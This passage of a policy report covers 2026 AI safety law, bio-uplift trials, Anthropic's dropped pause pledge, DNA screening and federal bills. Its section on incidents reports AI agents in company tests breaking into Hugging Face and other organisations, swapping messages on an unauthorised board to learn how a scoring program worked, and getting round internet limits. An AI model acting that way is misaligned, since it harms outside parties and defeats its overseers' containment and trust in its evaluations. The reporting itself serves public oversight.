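A fine of $1 million is small for these companies. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, whereas the EU's maximum fine for the same developer is at least €15 million.

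SB 53 gives California some influence over large developers, because the state can fine them for breaking their own safety frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a certain kind of model, that promise is therefore close to a legal duty. But the developer chooses what to promise, and the possibility of a fine gives it a reason to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely.

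### New York, Illinois and California's laws of 2026

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version forbade releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than SB 53's, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

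Bommasani and colleagues noted in their report to Newsom that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering published safety protocols and annual independent audits. Illinois has since enacted SB 315.

California returned to outside checks in September 2026 with two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, both of which began as bills in 2025. SB 813 would originally have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 began as a plan for AI auditors to enrol with the state and for the public to be able to report auditors' misconduct. An audit is worth little if the auditor is incompetent or depends on the company for future work. SB 1047 would have required audits before there was an established profession to do them.

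Congress could still override some of these state laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, supports the general approach of one bipartisan draft bill but wants it to override fewer state laws.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

The law's visible results are documents, such as the framework Anthropic published in December 2025, shortly before the duty to publish one began. Large developers must also now publish risk summaries with new models. Because several did this voluntarily before 2026, much of the benefit is that they can't quietly stop.

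SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until 2027. Outsiders therefore can't learn from the state how many incidents developers have reported, if any.

The summary may also leave out events that many people would expect to find in it. SB 53 counts only four kinds of critical safety incident:

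- theft of a model, or tampering with it, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

As far as is publicly known, nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53 would therefore have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the incident met every condition of the law's fourth definition of a reportable incident. SB 1047, the vetoed bill, had a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That bill would have been more likely to require a report, which OpenAI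 would have had to make within three days.

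## Biological weapons: safeguards adopted before any known AI-aided attack

The drafters of SB 1047 had biological weapons in mind as well as cyberattacks. Many researchers and AI companies fear that a language model could help an amateur do what now takes a trained scientist. Biological attacks have happened without AI. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. No AI-aided biological attack is publicly known, so the risk is still unmaterialised. Two AI companies nevertheless adopted stricter safeguards against such attacks in 2025, and the US government tightened its rules on ordering DNA in November 2026.

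### If-then commitments

Both companies were acting on earlier if-then commitments. Transformer credits the idea to METR, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the UK government and Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. In Karnofsky's (2024) version, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments in the journal *Science* in 2024, according to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*.

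A commitment links a threshold, a test and a safeguard. The threshold is a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone with a science degree who wants to make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the company uses substitutes, such as exam questions for virologists or trials in which volunteers write plans with and without the model. If the results come too close to the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model.

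This seemed to answer the evidence dilemma because nobody has to predict when the ability will arrive. A company can prepare the safeguard early and put it fully into effect only if tests show it is needed. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the aim as preparing for such risks without slowing new technology unnecessarily. But the scheme protects people only if the tests can show when a model has reached the threshold and the company then keeps its promise, and both have proved difficult.

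### Safeguards switched on as a precaution

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At ASL-2, the company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and guards against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds measures strong enough to stop sophisticated criminals or terrorists, but not governments.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required them if a model reached the threshold or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. Opus 4 had done too well on the tests for Anthropic to rule the danger out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, lists an uplift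 of 2.53 times for Opus 4 in Anthropic's own trial and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-2.

The policy therefore put the burden of proof on the developer, as stronger versions of the precautionary principle do. Anthropic could act quickly because it had started work on the safeguards before it needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model did not require ASL-3, but the company expected that a later one might.

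OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. Its Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer, as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Forecasters in the survey of 421 people had given this change of rating a 30% chance.

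Company thresholds still depend heavily on judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, but the rating was for cybersecurity.

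### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI systems were outscoring specialists on written tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a beginner, unlike a virologist, may not know what to do with a good answer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. The main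 measure was how many people completed three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecasters had underestimated AI systems' mathematics scores, but here they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI. They also expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it.

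So few people succeeded that the trial can't settle how much AI helped. The difference between the groups is −1.4 percentage points. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval on a difference between two proportions is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups. With 4 out of 77 and 5 out of 76, the part after the ± sign is 7.5 points, and the interval runs from −8.8 to +6.1 points. Doubling the internet group's rate would add 6.6 points, which is just outside. However, this formula is unreliable when there are only a handful of successes. Newcombe's method, which copes better with small numbers, gives −9.9 to +6.9 points, and a doubling is just inside.

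Both comparisons also assume that the true success rate without AI is exactly 6.6%, although that figure is based on five people. The ratio of the two rates is a better measure because its interval allows for uncertainty in both. Hong and colleagues put the ratio at 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

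Even if AI doubled the true success rate from 3.5% to 7%, the internet group would do better by luck in about 12% of trials this size. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They then pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial to have more successes to analyse. For a typical task, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of at least some benefit. The same analysis estimated a multiplier of only 1.32 for the whole sequence of three core tasks, so the 1.42 should not be compounded across them. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a measure fixed in advance.

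Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages monitored, and 68.8% of them learned to keep cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People with AI lost some confidence in it over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

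The trial was easier than real life in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. But it may have understated how much AI can help people who are better at using it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

### What newer evidence adds

A trial published in the same month, in which 57 novices did biology tasks entirely on a computer, found a much larger effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to Scale AI, a company that helped run the study, novices with AI did better than trained experts on several tests. Most participants said the models' safeguards gave them little difficulty. But *Novice Uplift?* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose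 from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

The two trials can be partly reconciled by the fact that AI helps people to plan, while laboratory work depends on practical skill. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many participants with AI had also planned badly. With other researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, they read the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks, concentrating on a planning step that participants did on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as getting this step right, of whom 12 completed the task. The new analysis found that only 29 had used an approach that could work. The success rate in the practical part could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

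The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but novices may still have other problems that better advice does not solve. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio also argues that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard. This is expert opinion, based on the group's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

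Developers have not always run better tests as their models have improved. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a small number of novices wrote plans with either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Because it compared Beam with another AI model, it also did not measure how much Beam adds compared with having no AI.

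The evidence does not establish whether Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent needed extra safeguards. Adding them was reasonable because they targeted a narrow set of requests and the companies could relax them later. Stopping work on a model would be a much more expensive response to the same uncertainty.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy also covered the more expensive response of pausing training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell too far behind. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Later versions added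 that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without similar safeguards.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Under the new text, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and the policy provides for outside reviewers. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

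The company gave several reasons:

- A pause by one company could make the world less safe. In a passage quoted by Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, Anthropic argued that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".
- The industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for.
- Thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Its experience with Opus 4 supports this.

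Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred a flexible policy to one that tied the company "to the mast".

The argument about competitors is serious. If a rival is a month behind and has weaker safeguards, a pause by Anthropic might delay a dangerous ability by only a month. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so this was already a reason not to make the pledge. The promise was valuable to outsiders only if they believed the company would keep it even when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

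Critics had already questioned whether such promises would hold. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) pointed out that the promises were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules on the most advanced models. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause because they have already passed triggers that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people. This is a fair warning that people easily get used to new abilities, but it is a weaker case for a pause, because nobody made those commitments in 2020 and a trigger as vague as "appears to deceive" could cover anything from a harmless test result to a real danger.

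*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* addresses Anthropic's worry about competitors more directly. Under the treaty, governments would agree on the trigger and check each other's compliance, so a company that stopped would not be stopping alone. Getting rival governments to sign would be difficult.

State law did not prevent the change. SB 53, which had been in force for less than eight weeks, lets large developers weaken their safety frameworks as long as they publish and explain the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards.

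If-then commitments therefore worked when the promised response was a fairly small burden and was useful whatever other companies did. Anthropic added the filters and security measures it had promised. But it withdrew the promise that would have meant falling behind its competitors, before any publicly known situation required the company to keep it.

### Screening orders for DNA

Company safeguards are also limited because a developer can no longer enforce them once it releases a model for anyone to download, as RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) explains. RAND stresses that information is only a small step towards an attack, because an attacker would still need materials, among other things. It recommends controlling access to both information and materials, detecting misuse early, and responding rapidly to an attack.

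Screening DNA orders controls access to materials. Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. It then decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order.

The case for screening DNA orders doesn't depend on a forecast about AI, because a dangerous order is worth stopping whether the customer got the idea from a language model, a textbook or a university course. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice back to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus chemically. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily. AI can still affect how well screening works. In 2025 researchers found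 that the software missed some sequences that AI had redesigned, and its makers issued fixes before the findings were published.

In April 2024 the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline, on 5 November 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The Initiative is a security organisation that campaigns for wider screening.

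Under the new policy, researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, use screening software that NIST has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run jobs that the software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027.

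The policy's main weakness is that it covers only buyers with federal money. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reporting from *Science* that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the money for its work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use.

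Support for going further is unusually wide. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies can easily support this because the cost falls mostly on DNA suppliers, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes. Suppliers that already screen also have a commercial reason to support a mandate, because they compete with suppliers that save money by not screening.

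American rules also cover only part of the market. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which wants screening on the agenda for talks between the two countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, reports that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures. She suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers, even without a treaty.

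Bipartisan bills are before both houses of Congress. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen its orders, and would set up audits to check compliance. Until Congress passes such a law, a later president can weaken or withdraw the November policy without congressional approval.

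## Break-ins by AI agents and the response of the United States government

In 2026, AI systems broke into real computer networks that nobody had told them to attack, but AI-aided biological attacks were still hypothetical. The break-ins happened while the companies that built the systems were testing their hacking ability, which researchers had measured for years and knew was improving quickly. The federal government had repealed its reporting requirement for advanced models in January 2025, and by the summer of 2026 it was relying on companies' voluntary cooperation. By early December, members of Congress had drafted several bills that would let officials stop a dangerous model, but none had passed.

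### Measuring how well AI can hack

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by itself, taking one action after another on a computer. Taking over a company's network usually requires many steps, and an intruder who gets stuck on one may gain nothing. Researchers therefore measure how long a task an agent can finish, as well as how many short puzzles it can solve.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. METR times skilled people on tasks of many lengths, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

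p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, because 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only two hours. The model itself may need just a few minutes for a task that takes a person all day.

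METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released nine months apart. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because METR's tasks don't give reliable results beyond that length.

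The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, applies the same idea to hacking. It first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. It then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that newer models had exceeded even the faster trend. As with the mathematics forecasts, the estimates understated progress.

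The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The simulated network had no staff looking for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended company. But at the same success rate, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

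These tests measured what a model could do when testers told it to attack, but not whether it would attack something outside the test or whether companies could confine it to the test environment.

### The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that, in its words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day.

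OpenAI and METR both published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on another company. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly after information about how the test's scoring program worked, not the answers.

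There were other incidents, and the public learned of several of them late.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July | Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website | May 2026 | 4 September | The agents used it as a message board |
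| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | A break-in at a widely used AI platform |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer 2026 | September | Probing of the sites |

Anthropic attributed its break-ins to badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. Irwin (2026) notes in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that OpenAI's managers had known about the German website for weeks before Reuters reported it. She adds that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

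The known damage is small, with no reported injuries. It consists of intrusions at a handful of organisations, unwanted software on 15 systems, and whatever the victims spent investigating and repairing their networks. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A court may therefore eventually set a monetary value on some of the damage.

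Break-ins by AI agents acting without orders have now happened, but none has caused mass casualties. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026) that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts should make it clear that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents are good evidence that two leading companies couldn't reliably contain or supervise their agents. They are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because breaking into an AI platform to learn about a scoring program falls far short of disabling a power grid.

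### The companies' pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on models that OpenAI meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In late September it stopped all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models worked with tools such as web browsers. OpenAI linked that pause to an agent that had got round limits on its internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot, but the Associated Press linked it to the probing of government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

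Anthropic halted cyber evaluations involving outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, to improve security. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which Anthropic would extend if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The company's shares had started trading less than two weeks earlier.

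In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, partly because a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Events in the following months show that companies can pause for a few weeks despite competition, at least when they have just been embarrassed. But each company decided for itself what to pause, when to pause it and when to resume.

### Federal policy before the attack

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first federal attempt to make developers report on their most advanced models. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order would have given officials a legal claim to some of OpenAI's test results, but it wouldn't have kept the company's agents inside their test. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets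 Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

For more than a year afterwards, the administration's main concern was state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The framework's aims, as summarised in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), have little to do with containing a dangerous model: it called on Congress to protect children, keep electricity prices from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI.

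When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials who had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security changed their view, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). This is one of the clearer cases of a capability surprise changing a government's policy before anyone had reported harm.

The change had limits. Officials drafted an order with a mandatory 90-day review before release, but on 21 May Trump cancelled the signing ceremony because the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text. Its review works as follows:

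1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, helps to develop classified tests of hacking ability. Its director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
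4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order also directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

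Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review, and the attack on Hugging Face came before that deadline. The review probably wouldn't have prevented the attack anyway, because it covers the weeks before a release, and OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model that the company was still testing.

### Whether the voluntary review has become approval

Section 3(c) of the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or approval requirement for AI models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary in form" but with many new procedures, including the classified tests and a pre-release review window run by the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the framework as broadly continuous with earlier federal policy, which relied on voluntary testing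 and partnerships. Lewis Brisbois calls it a notable departure for this administration. Both descriptions are fair, since companies could still refuse, but the government now planned to examine models before their public release.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. This is weak evidence that approval is now required in practice, because it is a passing remark in a newsletter and they give no example of a release that officials refused.

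The remark is plausible, though. A company that wants federal contracts has good reasons not to release a model over the NSA's objections. The government also has other powers over AI companies, such as the export controls that reportedly kept the European Union waiting months to test Mythos. The best evidence would be a case where officials objected to a release, because the company's response would show how voluntary the system is.

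If approval really has become necessary, an informal system is in some ways worse than a legal one, even for the companies. A company can't easily appeal against a refusal that has no official status, and outsiders can't judge the standard because the tests are classified. The Congressional Research Service points out that participating companies may also face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, and that federal systems holding so many sensitive details could become a target for attackers.

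### The September accord and its deadline

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. They promised internal safety controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord has no legal force, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". According to AP, the accord does not rule out later regulation.

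*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has given developers of frontier models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses this deadline would apparently break its commitment without breaking the law.

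The main advantage of this approach is speed. Developers are supposed to have auditors about three months after the accord, far sooner than a new regulator could start work. The main weakness is that each company picks and pays its own auditor and can limit what the auditor sees. Amodei has asked for independent auditors with the same access as employees, which suggests that ordinary audits may not be enough.

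### What the federal bills would do

Several bills in Congress would replace these promises with legal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligence".

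| Proposal | What triggers it | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training with more than 10^26 operations, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Independent organisations licensed by the government | The commerce secretary, in case of an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act | A planned release of an advanced model | Independent organisations | The government, by refusing approval |
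| SAFE AI Act | A planned release, or planned use inside the company | Government evaluators based in the company | The commerce secretary |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Ability that matches or exceeds people's, or is enough to dominate them | The announced definition names no tester | The ban would cover every such system |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws in California and New York. Developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo independent reviews, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a Republican sponsor who likes that the bill covers only a handful of companies. The bill includes an emergency power to suspend or restrict development, described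 in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), but outside an emergency it wouldn't require models to meet any federal safety standard.

MONITOR would create a licensing system, which is a substantive rule. It is stronger than the ban on unreasonably risky releases in California's vetoed SB 1047, because a developer would need permission before releasing a model instead of facing a lawsuit afterwards. But approval required only at release would come too late to prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

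The SAFE AI Act deals with this problem more directly. Government evaluators would test models before their developers used them internally, and every model would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so a company in Hugging Face's position wouldn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI had intended the attack. The bill would also impose civil penalties and allow states to adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

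The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let the center ban fully automated AI research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems and progress accelerates. Amodei has proposed the milder measure of making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one.

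Independent organisations that test AI systems can hire specialists more easily than a government department can, but those that depend on a few large customers have a reason to be lenient. Government evaluators don't have that problem, although agencies often lack the staff and expertise they need. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers also lack the security clearances for some of the work. His bill would assign the testing to the NSA, which would have 30 days for each review, with a possible 30-day extension. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. That protects companies from delays at an understaffed agency, but it also means that understaffing would weaken the law.

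Some bills inspired by the Hugging Face attack would not cover it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The European Commission has a similar problem with the AI Act, but American legislators could still avoid it by changing a definition.

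### The case for a ban

Sanders and Casar think that testing and slowing down are not enough. Casar argues in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". If a company can't control a system, a safety plan or a later fine will not help much. AP quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Amodei himself has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

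Amodei opposes a ban. He thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible, that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and that companies can build AI safely. His company would lose a great deal from a ban, but that doesn't refute his argument about other countries. An American ban would need either a treaty or confidence that no foreign developer is close behind.

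The definition is also difficult to apply. It covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", and AI systems already outperform most people on many benchmarks. The ImageNet results showed that whether a machine has overtaken people can depend on which people took the test. The other half of the definition, which covers systems capable of dominating humans or overthrowing the government, is closer to what the sponsors fear. Nobody can safely test for that by letting a system try, so officials would need a measurable substitute, which would reopen the argument about thresholds.

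### An 18-month wait

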